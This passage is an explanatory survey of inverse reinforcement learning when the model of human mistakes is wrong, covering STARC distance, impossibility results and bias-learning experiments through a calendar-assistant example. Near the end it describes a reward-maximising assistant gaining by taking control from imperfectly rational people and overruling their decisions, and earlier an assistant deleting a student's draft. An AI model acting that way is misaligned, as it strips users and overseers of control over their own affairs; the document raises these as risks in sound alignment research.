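The obvious measure is the straight-line distance between two reward functions, treating each as a point whose coordinates are its rewards. The table applies this measure to the three slots from the earlier example, assuming the same three slots are available every time. It lists the rewards for Tuesday at 9am, Tuesday at 3pm and Thursday, in that order.

| First reward function | Second reward function | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
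|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (goal E) | 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 (goal E) | 7, 6, 5 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 0 (goal E) | 0, 2, 2 (goal C) | 3.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | −0.02, −0.01, 0 | 0.04 | 1 |

The members of each of the first two pairs are far apart in straight-line distance, although they rank every policy in the same order. The members of the last pair are very close together but rank every policy in opposite orders, so an assistant that learned one instead of the other would do exactly the wrong thing.

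The last column uses STARC ("standardised reward comparison"), a measure that Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023. STARC first removes differences due to potential shaping and *S′-redistribution*, neither of which can affect how policies rank. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. To do this, STARC replaces each reward function with the one that has the smallest straight-line length among all those that differ from it only in these two ways. It then rescales each result to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between the two. For the goals in the table, the replacement amounts to subtracting the average, so goal E becomes 1, 0, −1, which the rescaling then divides by 1.41.

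A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two functions are almost unrelated. Their formula gives 0.5 for an angle of 60 degrees and about 0.71 for a right angle, but a distance of 0.5 is still a very large error.

The STARC distance also limits the harm an assistant can do. If the assistant replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the learned reward function, the person's loss, as a share of the gap in value between their best and worst possible policies, is at most a constant times that distance.

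### Mistakes that do little harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier used a simpler test of whether the learned and true reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, rank all policies the same way. An observer that assumes perfect choices fails even the easier version after any departure from that assumption, because it infers the reward from every mistake as if it were optimal.

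Boltzmann rationality is much less sensitive to error. An observer with the wrong value for the noise parameter β still ranks all policies correctly, because changing β has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. This holds even if the person's β depends on what they want, for example because they take more care over some goals than others. The result also holds for errors in the maximum causal entropy model's noise parameter.

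This is consistent with the earlier finding that a wrong β can make an observer far too confident. That observer had only a few bookings and chose between two goals with fixed scores. The observer here has an unlimited record and can scale the rewards up or down to fit it.

On the easier test, the assumption of Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about much more than β. It still leads to the correct best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever pattern the remaining mistakes follow. This condition is one way to define "roughly optimal" precisely. The person who made random errors meets it, but the person with the habit doesn't, because they picked 9am more often than either of the better slots. They would meet it if the habit determined fewer than a third of their bookings.

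The guarantee covers only the best actions. If someone chooses Tuesday at 3pm half the time, 9am 30% of the time and Thursday 20% of the time, the observer will correctly learn that 3pm is best. It will also conclude that 9am is better than Thursday, which may be wrong, and this matters when 3pm is unavailable. The observer must also know the discount factor and the transition probabilities exactly.

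### Slightly different behaviour, opposite goals

Suppose the person chooses between 3pm and 9am, and the reward for 3pm is 0.01 higher. With β = 1, they pick 3pm 50.25% of the time. If the reward for 9am were 0.01 higher instead, they would pick 3pm 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point in how often they pick 3pm therefore separates two opposite reward functions, which have a STARC distance of 1.

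Skalse and Abate use pairs like this to prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a STARC distance below 1 if the person's policy differs at all from the predicted one. A model is continuous if small changes in reward lead to small changes in behaviour, as in both Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. A shortage of data can have the same effect as a wrong model. If the person who slightly prefers 3pm made 100 bookings, there would be about a 44% chance that more were for 9am than for 3pm.

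Someone who is almost indifferent loses very little if the assistant picks the wrong slot. STARC counts this as a complete failure because it measures the loss relative to the most the person could have lost. In a longer paper later in 2024, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof shows a problem only for reward functions very close to zero, which may be unlikely. But a person who cares a lot about avoiding 9am and clicks almost at random would leave the same record as someone almost indifferent, and would lose a lot if the assistant picked the wrong slot.

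A preference that shows clearly in behaviour helps prevent this error. If 3pm is better by a full point, the person picks it 73% of the time, and a shift of one or two percentage points can't reverse the conclusion. Requiring the rewards to be large doesn't solve the problem, because only the difference between them affects the choice. With rewards of 5.01 for 3pm and 5 for 9am, that difference is only 0.01.

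### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who uses the wrong discount factor can't be sure of finding the optimal policies. They assumed that a nearly correct factor would still give a nearly correct reward function. Their 2024 paper shows that this isn't guaranteed either.

The earlier choice between accepting a meeting and keeping the morning free for a report has two states in which something happens: the pending request and the free morning. The second reward function below comes from the first by potential shaping, using the observer's discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of −1,000 for the free morning.

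| | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the meeting | 4 | 4 |
| Decline it and keep the morning free | 0 | −900 |
| Write the report in the free morning | 10 | 1,010 |
| Value of declining if γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of declining if γ = 0.89 | 8.9 | −1.1 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the shaping cancels out, so the observer expects the same behaviour from both reward functions and cannot tell them apart from any number of bookings. At 0.89, the shaping leaves a remainder of (0.9 − 0.89) × −1,000 = −10. A person with that discount factor would decline the meeting under the first reward function and accept it under the second. If the observer infers the second reward function when the first is true, an assistant that plans with the person's real discount factor will accept meetings the person would have declined.

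Planning with 0.9 instead can still leave the observer with a large error. We can use the person's discount factor to build another pair of reward functions under which the person behaves identically, but whose optimal choices differ at 0.9. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so can give only one answer. With enough shaping, the two reward functions can be opposites, at a STARC distance of 1, and any single answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

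This is the basis of Skalse and Abate's theorem that no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The theorem covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for models with hyperbolic discounting.

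An observer that looks only at the day of the meeting doesn't need to choose a discount factor, but ignoring the next day is the same as assuming a factor of zero. This is a large error if the person's real factor is 0.9.

### A slightly wrong idea of what happens next

The same problem arises if the observer is wrong about the consequences of actions. Suppose it assumes a colleague confirms half of all bookings. A reward of 2 whether or not the colleague confirms then has the same average as a reward of 102 if they confirm and −98 if they decline, so the observer can't tell from behaviour which reward is correct. Changing a reward in this way is called S′-redistribution.

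If the colleague actually confirms 45% of the time, the first reward function still gives an average of 2, but the second gives 0.45 × 102 − 0.55 × 98 = −8. Under the second function, a mistake of five percentage points is enough to make the booking worth avoiding. With larger rewards and losses, a smaller mistake would be enough. Skalse and Abate prove that, as with discounting, no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed if any of the transition probabilities are wrong.

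They also give an example with a robot on a grid. On slippery ground, a robot that tries to move right may slide diagonally up or down. Two reward functions can value the straight and diagonal moves so that both favour going right on slippery ground, while on firm ground one favours right and the other left. An observer that watches the robot only on slippery ground can't tell the two reward functions apart.

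Attaching rewards to actions rather than outcomes removes only part of this freedom. Potential shaping can still add a large amount to the state in which the colleague has confirmed. The observer averages this amount over its predictions of what the colleague will do, so the sum is wrong if the predicted probabilities are wrong.

### When errors stay in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It assumes that the reward function depends on a list of unknown numbers, θ, and measures error by the squared straight-line distance between the inferred and true θ.

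They begin with a negative result of their own, for cases where actions vary continuously, such as how hard to push a lever. For any set of recorded actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but is unusually likely to take those actions. The squared error in the inferred θ can then be more than half of the largest possible value. This person is very contrived, and might strongly favour pushing the lever with a force of exactly 0.412 while having no special liking for 0.411 or 0.413.

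The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that a single θ fits the data best. The other, *strong log-concavity*, is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as θ changes, at a rate of at least some constant c. Hong and colleagues then prove that, on average over possible records,

squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the person's policy and the model

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the actual probability of the person's actions and the probability the model assigned them. The limit on the error is proportional to this divergence, so any improvement in the model lowers the limit.

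They also bound the divergence itself when the discount factor is wrong:

divergence ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the person's discount factor and the observer's. A tiny error in γ now has a tiny effect, which is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because the assumptions differ. In the calendar example, the observer's model predicts the same behaviour however much shaping we add, so the fit doesn't get worse in that direction. Strong log-concavity requires the fit to get worse in every direction, which rules out the pairs of reward functions that Skalse and Abate's proof relies on.

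The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With three actions, rewards of up to 10, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 55. If the person always took an action to which the model assigned a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence would be only 14.

### Testing the hopeful result

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction in three grid worlds of eight squares by four. An agent could head for a distant goal past lava, or stop at a closer waypoint with a lower reward. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer inferred the reward at the goal, which was 3, from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often this unintended movement happened, and others discounted the future too heavily. As these biases grew, the error in the inferred reward grew less than in proportion to the divergence.

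They found the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft or were still learning to fly it.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a simplified version and trained a program to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation of the real players. The inferred position became more accurate as the model improved, and a small error in the model never caused a very large error in the position.

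Skalse and Abate object that opposite reward functions can be close in straight-line distance, that several reward functions usually fit real data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues partly concede all three points. They set aside whether the reward function is unique to study misspecification on its own. They also give a simple counterexample to log-concavity, a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

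The first objection matters less for the experiments than for the theory. If the unknown is the position of a landing pad, straight-line distance measures how far the observer's guess is from the pad. But each experiment had only one unknown number, so the reward function could not contain large amounts of undetected shaping. The results are good evidence for an assistant that knows everything about its user's task except one preference, but much weaker evidence for one that has to work out what the task is.

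The experiments also concern gradual departures from the model, unlike those in which Chan and colleagues got much worse inferences by assuming Boltzmann rationality for people with quite different biases.

### How much a smaller set of goals helps

Skalse and Abate's negative results are worst cases. A model fails their test if the observer could go badly wrong for a single reward function, even if it would do well for nearly all the others. These cases can be strange. In the discounting example, the second reward function gives a penalty of 900 for keeping a morning free, a reward of 1,010 for writing a report, and a reward of only 4 for a meeting.

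A smaller error in the discount factor does damage only when the rewards are more extreme. This table shows how large the potential must be to reverse the choice between accepting and declining in the same example.

| Person's discount factor (observer assumes 0.9) | Size of potential needed |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | 490 |
| 0.85 | 90 |
| 0.80 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 |

Suppose the observer considers only rewards between −20 and 20. Shaping in this direction can then go no further than giving −9 for keeping the morning free and 20 for the report. If the person's discount factor is really 0.89, this changes the value of declining by only 0.1, and the choice doesn't reverse unless the factor is below 0.65. The cap also limits the error from the colleague's replies. The most extreme rewards that average 2 are 20 and −16, and if the colleague confirms 45% of the time instead of 50%, the average falls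 to 0.2 but stays positive.

A cap of this kind works only if the person's true reward function satisfies it. Skalse and Abate make the same point about any restriction on the set of reward functions, and show how to weaken the requirement. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of being in the restricted set, and the observer picks from that set whenever it can, any guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability.

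Their 2023 paper gives an extreme example in which the observer knows that only one transition carries reward, such as finishing the report. A wrong discount factor may do no harm in this case, because it doesn't affect which policies are best. But most bookings involve more than one consideration, and the discount factor matters whenever the person has to weigh something now against something later.

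Skalse and Abate also write that a behavioural model can't realistically be free of misspecification, "except possibly for in narrow domains". They don't explain this exception or say which domains they mean. The remark is about how accurate a model can be, and doesn't imply that an inaccurate model is safer in a narrow domain. Narrow IRL more plausibly has the other advantage, a smaller set of goals. An assistant that considers only ordinary reasons for moving a meeting can reject a reward function with a 900-point penalty for free mornings, even though that function is consistent with the person's behaviour.

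### When a nearby goal explains the person's behaviour

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a positive result that holds even if the person is wrong about their goals. In its setting, an observer chooses which of several environments to watch the person in and tries to learn a reward function that works in all of them. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

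The main results assume that the person acts on the true reward function with a known amount of noise. An appendix relaxes this assumption. The person may instead behave as though they had a slightly different reward function, provided that it is the same one in every environment. The paper proves that an assistant's loss in any of the environments is then at most a constant times

estimation error + the person's own loss

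The first term shrinks as the observer gathers more demonstrations. The second is the most the person loses in any of the environments by acting on the slightly wrong reward function. No amount of data removes it, because the observer is learning the goal that fits the person's behaviour, which isn't quite the true one. So the assistant can do about as well as the person, up to the constant, but the proof doesn't show that it will do better.

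Assuming the wrong noise level is one case of this, because it amounts to rescaling the rewards. The limit on the person's loss then grows with the square of the mismatch. If the person is 10% more reliable than the observer assumes, the factor is 0.1² = 0.01, and if they are 50% more reliable, it is 0.25. The same mistake is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis, because rescaling doesn't change how policies rank. It causes a loss here because the assistant also acts with some randomness, and the scale of the rewards determines how random its actions are.

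The condition that one reward function must explain the person in every environment is demanding. Cao and colleagues showed that in a single environment, some reward function can fit almost any behaviour. A person who gives slightly too much weight to avoiding travel could meet the condition, but the driver who failed to notice ice probably could not, because even a made-up liking for ice reproduced their driving poorly.

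The alternative reward function also has to be very close to the true one, and how close depends on the horizon. The paper's experiments have 100 steps, little noise, and feature weights with a total length of at most 1. With those settings, the proof works only if the two sets of weights differ by no more than about 0.000005, ignoring differences that can't affect behaviour. With three steps and a noise parameter of 1 instead of 20, the limit would be about 0.08.

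## Can a person's mistakes be learned together with their goals?

An observer can infer a person's goals more accurately when its model of their behaviour fits them closely, but so far someone has had to write that model in advance. Learning the person's mistakes and goals from the same record of behaviour would be more convenient. A calendar assistant might then learn that someone clicks on the first slot out of habit.

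An assistant also needs a model of the person's mistakes to do better than the person. If it acts only on predictions of the person's bookings, even perfect ones, it will book exactly what they would have booked, including any clashes. To improve on that, it has to identify which bookings to correct. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" of inverse reinforcement learning.

### The easy goal inference problem

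Christiano posed what he called the easy goal inference problem to separate this difficulty from any shortage of data or computing power. The observer gets unlimited computation and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

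One reason is that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, doesn't help tell mistakes from goals. The lookup table already predicts the person perfectly, but it doesn't show which entries are mistakes. It includes the person's answers to every possible question, but those answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, since people can be wrong about themselves or say what sounds good.

There may also be no clear line between a person's mistakes and their goals. If human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes, it is unclear what a "perfect" version of the person would do. Christiano thought the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising was something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone building an assistant is looking for. He expected describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals to be no easier than describing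 all their behaviour. Cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

### Five explanations of the same bookings

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) turned part of this worry into a theorem in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, presented at NeurIPS as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

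Suppose every meeting request offers a person two slots, one of which clashes with another commitment. In the morning they book the free slot, but in the evening they are tired and click whichever slot comes first.

| Request arrives | Clear slot | Person books |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | First | First |
| Morning | Second | Second |
| Evening | First | First |
| Evening | Second | First |

The natural explanation is that the person wants to avoid clashes and gets careless in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives four others. The last column shows what happens if an assistant takes over the four bookings and maximises the inferred reward function without making mistakes.

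| What the person wants | How they plan | Clear slots the assistant books |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid clashes | Best slot in the morning, first slot in the evening | 4 of 4 |
| Nothing | Follow a fixed rule, whatever they want | 2 of 4 on average, choosing at random |
| To make exactly the bookings they make | Always the best slot | 3 of 4 |
| To avoid the bookings they make | Always the worst slot | 1 of 4 |
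| To have clashes | Worst slot in the morning, first slot in the evening | 0 of 4 |

All five explanations reproduce the person's bookings perfectly. In the third, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so a fully rational planner returns their policy. The fourth reverses both the reward function and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. The fifth reverses both parts of the natural explanation in the same way.

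The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns the policy, which proves the theorem. So without assumptions about the planner, a person's behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

Potential shaping also left many reward functions possible, but observing the person in other circumstances could sometimes rule some of them out. Here the observer already knows what the person does in every state. Observing them in more environments may not help, because an unrestricted planner can do anything in a new environment.

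Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever an assistant does, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible under any policy. For example, if one slot is worth 1 and the other −1, the largest possible loss is 2. An assistant that doesn't know which is which will lose 1 on average if it picks at random.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right explanation

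Some of these explanations look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

The first part shows that the contrived pairs are also simple. Take the shortest program for the natural pair and run it to get the person's policy. A few more lines turn the policy into the second, third or fourth pair in the table. None of these can therefore be much longer than the natural pair, or than any other compatible pair. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen pair is very short.)

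The fifth pair is about as simple as the first, because it only replaces "best" with "worst" and "avoid clashes" with "have clashes". The two pairs predict the same bookings, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Confusing these two is the most dangerous mistake, because an assistant with the fifth pair's reward function would seek out clashes.

The second part of the argument is that the natural pair is probably more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and the policy alone doesn't contain this information. Suppose a person has 20 quirks like the evening clicks, and each could be a mistake or a preference. All 2²⁰ ways to sort them, over a million, fit the same behaviour, and picking out one takes 20 yes-or-no answers.

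People's judgements don't supply these answers consistently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values.

This second part is weaker than the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The natural pair may be very complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If behaviour comes from goals and biases, the shortest program for the policy may have to compute those goals and biases. The contrived pairs would then contain the natural one and be slightly longer. In the calendar example, the natural pair is about as short as any description of the four bookings. But even if the natural pair were the simplest, its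 advantage over the fifth pair could be tiny.

Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the contrived pairs are still simple when they measure a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each contrived pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard contrived pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all states and another in the rest.

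### Assumptions and evidence that could decide

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Every successful method makes such assumptions. Evans and colleagues' model did well at separating temptation from a liking for donuts, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it considered only six planners, none of which represented a person trying to do badly. They don't mean this as a criticism, since some restriction was necessary.

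The observer could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one possible pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat her full house, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this situation, yet they lead to the same action.

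If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That would distinguish the two explanations, provided we knew what the parts of the procedure stood for. A variable labelled "chance of winning" in a program might track something else, and human brains have no labels at all. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but we would again be relying on assumptions about how goals lead to actions.

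### Learning biases from simulated people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a person's biases can be learned with only a few assumptions. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer that considered no bias except hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

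One approach to learning a person's mistakes together with their goals assumes that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who always pursues the opposite of their goals also plans consistently. The approach therefore also assumes either that the observer knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

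In the calendar example, assuming the person acts near-optimally rules out planners that seek out the worst slot or ignore the person's goals. But it also favours the third explanation over the natural one, because in the third the person never makes a mistake. Knowing the person's goals in some cases can correct this. If the observer has seen the person click on the first slot in the evening when they were definitely trying to avoid a clash, it can learn that such clicks are mistakes.

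Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, which takes a description of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. If the person's goals are known in some tasks, the observer first trains the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the unknown reward functions until the predicted behaviour matches the person's. If no goals are known, the observer first trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour and estimates the reward functions, then adjusts the network and the reward functions together to fit the person's behaviour.

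The simulated people moved around randomly generated 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of people. One planned optimally, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. The other two discounted the future hyperbolically, but only one of them anticipated its own temptation. Each kind came in a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. The observer received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the version of the experiment with known goals, it knew the reward function for 7,000 of them.

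The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an optimal planner collected using the inferred reward functions. The overall averages are from the paper, and the first two columns average its results for each group of six.

| Observer's method | People without noise | People with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect choices | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational choices | 75% | 85% | 80% |
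| Network that learned biases from known goals | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that learned biases, starting near optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learned biases with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning, assuming nearly perfect choices | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average. But for people whose choices had no noise, it was no better than assuming perfect choices, and for people whose choices were noisy, the method that started near optimality barely beat the Boltzmann assumption. The main advantage was that nobody had to choose between the two assumptions. Known goals helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the observer got about 99% of the reward, compared with about 76% under the Boltzmann assumption.

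The 3% result supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and tested how well each network predicted the person's next actions, the network with neither assumption did best, even though the reward function it had learned was almost worthless. For people who planned optimally, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the network that started near optimality.

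Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from planning with a neural network was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. The last row supports this for people without noise, where exact planning with the wrong model collected 96%, more than any network did. Exact planning failed with noisy people, but that doesn't show that learning biases was necessary, because an exact planner that allowed for noise might have done much better. The tasks also tolerated errors, because an assistant mostly needed to find the square with the highest reward, and biased people often go there too.

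In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that he had expected known goals to help much more than they did. He had also come to mostly agree with the argument that a model needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, and that Boltzmann rationality is a natural way to do both. He still expected that assuming Boltzmann rationality would lead to the wrong goals when people make systematic errors. He was not at all convinced that the paper would matter for aligning very capable AI systems. He thought a helpful system would infer people's preferences from many sources, such as reading, surveys and checking its plans with people. He expected much less than a fifth of this inference to come from watching people do the task.

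### Learning habits while the person acts

Laidlaw and Dragan took a different approach in 2022. They assumed that the observer knows the goal and tried to learn the person's systematic errors within a few minutes. Instead of treating each choice as a separate decision, as ordinary Boltzmann rationality does, they apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer thinks policies with a higher J(π) are more likely. It then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it watches the person, so if the person repeats an odd choice, the observer learns to expect that choice again.

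There are too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies, rewarding it for producing good and varied ones. They then used these policies to generate thousands of examples of behaviour, and trained a second network to predict each action from the ones before it.

They tested the new model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a system trained on a separate set of human games to imitate people, although it used less than three minutes of each person's play.

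Robots built on it also cooperated better than robots built on ordinary Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. Their partner was a program trained to imitate people. Surprisingly, robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots that couldn't, so the gain may have come from training with more varied partners rather than from learning an individual's habits.

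Laidlaw and Dragan left using this model to infer goals for future work. Doing so would reduce one kind of error, because the observer would no longer have to count four identical 9am bookings as four separate decisions. But the bookings would still count as evidence that the person wants to meet early, even if the person wants to avoid clashes and clicks on 9am out of habit. With this model, the observer can identify a habit as a mistake only if they already know the person's goal.

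Later work has mostly made the models more flexible or the calculations easier. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaced the single β with one that depends on the state. For the calendar user, β could be high in the morning and low in the evening. The observer would then put less weight on evening bookings, but the model would predict random evening clicks rather than clicks on the first slot. With a varying β, the observer also can no longer tell whether the person is careless in the evening or just cares less about evening requests.

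*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) divides the problem into two standard steps, estimating the person's policy and then solving a linear equation for the reward function. Several reward functions can be equivalent, so the method uses a convention to select one. The paper notes that if the person doesn't choose as the model assumes, the answer is still well defined but need not be their real reward function. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, similarly notes that a reward function may also reflect a traveller's beliefs and constraints if the data leave these out.

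Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that Laidlaw and Dragan's model, like other work on learning people's mistakes, assumes that the person's policy stays the same. This assumption fails for someone who is gradually getting over a habit.

The remaining option is to change the person's behaviour to fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether people can be led to express their preferences the way a learning algorithm expects. Shuffling the slots in a calendar would serve a similar purpose.

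### What changes when the goals are narrow

The impossibility result applies to a person's calendar as much as to their whole life, and all five explanations above concern only meetings. Christiano's view that goal inference works in narrow domains is compatible with this result because he assumes that people behave approximately rationally in those domains. Such assumptions are easier to defend when the domain is narrow.

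Hardly anyone would object to an assistant that assumed people prefer to avoid clashes. This assumption rules out the worst explanations of a person's behavior, but it also gives the assistant much of the answer in advance. There is no comparable agreement about what people want from their careers.

Situations where the person's goal is known are also easier to arrange. The assistant could ask the person to book a few meetings in the evening, tell them the aim is to avoid clashes, and see how often they click on the first slot anyway. For more general choices, Filan mentions paying people in lottery tickets, a method from economics. Someone who cares only about the prize values two tickets exactly twice as much as one. In either case, the observer has to assume that people plan the same way during the test as they normally do, though they may take more care.

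A person's behavior on a narrow task also has fewer quirks to sort into mistakes and preferences, and the assistant can ask about them one at a time. Most people can reliably answer a question like "Did you mean to book over your three o'clock call?" The assistant still has to assume that the answer is honest and well informed, but that assumption is much safer than it would be for someone's account of their deepest values.

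An error model also gives the assistant a reason to overrule the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises its inferred reward function will gain by taking control from anyone who isn't fully rational, if it can. If its error model is wrong, it will overrule good decisions. When a narrow assistant can't tell whether the evening clicks are mistakes, it is safer to copy them. Three out of four slots it books will then be clear, as they are when the person books, and it will miss only the chance to correct the fourth.

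## What can be inferred under weaker assumptions about the person?

Learning a full model of someone's mistakes is hard, and assuming they make almost none is often wrong. A designer can make a weaker assumption instead. For example, the designer might assume that the person's losses stay below some limit or shrink with practice, that the person plans only a few steps ahead, or that the person knows the assistant is watching and wants to teach it.

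### A limit on how much the person loses

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make no assumption about how mistakes arise. The designer only states a number ε, the most by which the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The observer then keeps every reward function for which

best achievable reward − reward the person achieves ≤ ε

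Both amounts are discounted averages per step. The rewards can't be negative and must sum to 1 over all states and actions, which gives ε a fixed scale. The rewards that meet these conditions form a *feasible reward set*. With ε = 0, the condition requires perfect choices, as Ng and Russell's inequalities did.

When rewards are rescaled to sum to 1, goal C gives the three slots 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The person who clicks on Tuesday at 9am out of habit in 40% of bookings, and otherwise avoids clashes, therefore loses an average of 0.2 per booking under this goal. Under goal E, which gives the slots 0.67, 0.33 and 0, they would lose 0.3. Any limit on this loss from 0.2 up to just below 0.3 keeps C, the true goal, and rules out E, the goal that misled the Boltzmann observer. Both goals remain possible if the limit is 0.3 or higher, and both are ruled out if it is below 0.2.

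If several people pursue the same goals, the observer can intersect their sets. Suppose Ann and Ben book meetings for a team that wants calls in the afternoon and visits in the morning. Half the requests are for calls and half are for visits. Ann books everything in the afternoon and Ben books everything in the morning, so each gets half the bookings wrong. Both have a limit of 0.1.

| Reward function | Call, afternoon | Call, morning | Visit, afternoon | Visit, morning | Ann's loss | Ben's loss |
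|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Afternoons only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mornings only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The true one reversed | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ben's record rules out the second reward function and Ann's rules out the third. With Ann's record alone, the team's best policy would lose 0.5 per booking under some of the remaining reward functions. With both records, the loss is at most 0.2. An observer that pooled the bookings and fitted a Boltzmann model would see each slot chosen half the time and conclude that the team has no preference between the slots.

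However, the reversed reward function also remains in the set, because a limit on someone's loss doesn't show which of their bookings are wrong. Kim and colleagues choose from the set by taking a policy the designer knows is bad and picking the reward function that puts the people's average furthest above it. If the designer knows that morning calls and afternoon visits are a bad combination, this method gives the right order for both kinds of meeting. They suggest random behaviour as a fallback, but that wouldn't help here, because Ann and Ben's average is the same as random booking.

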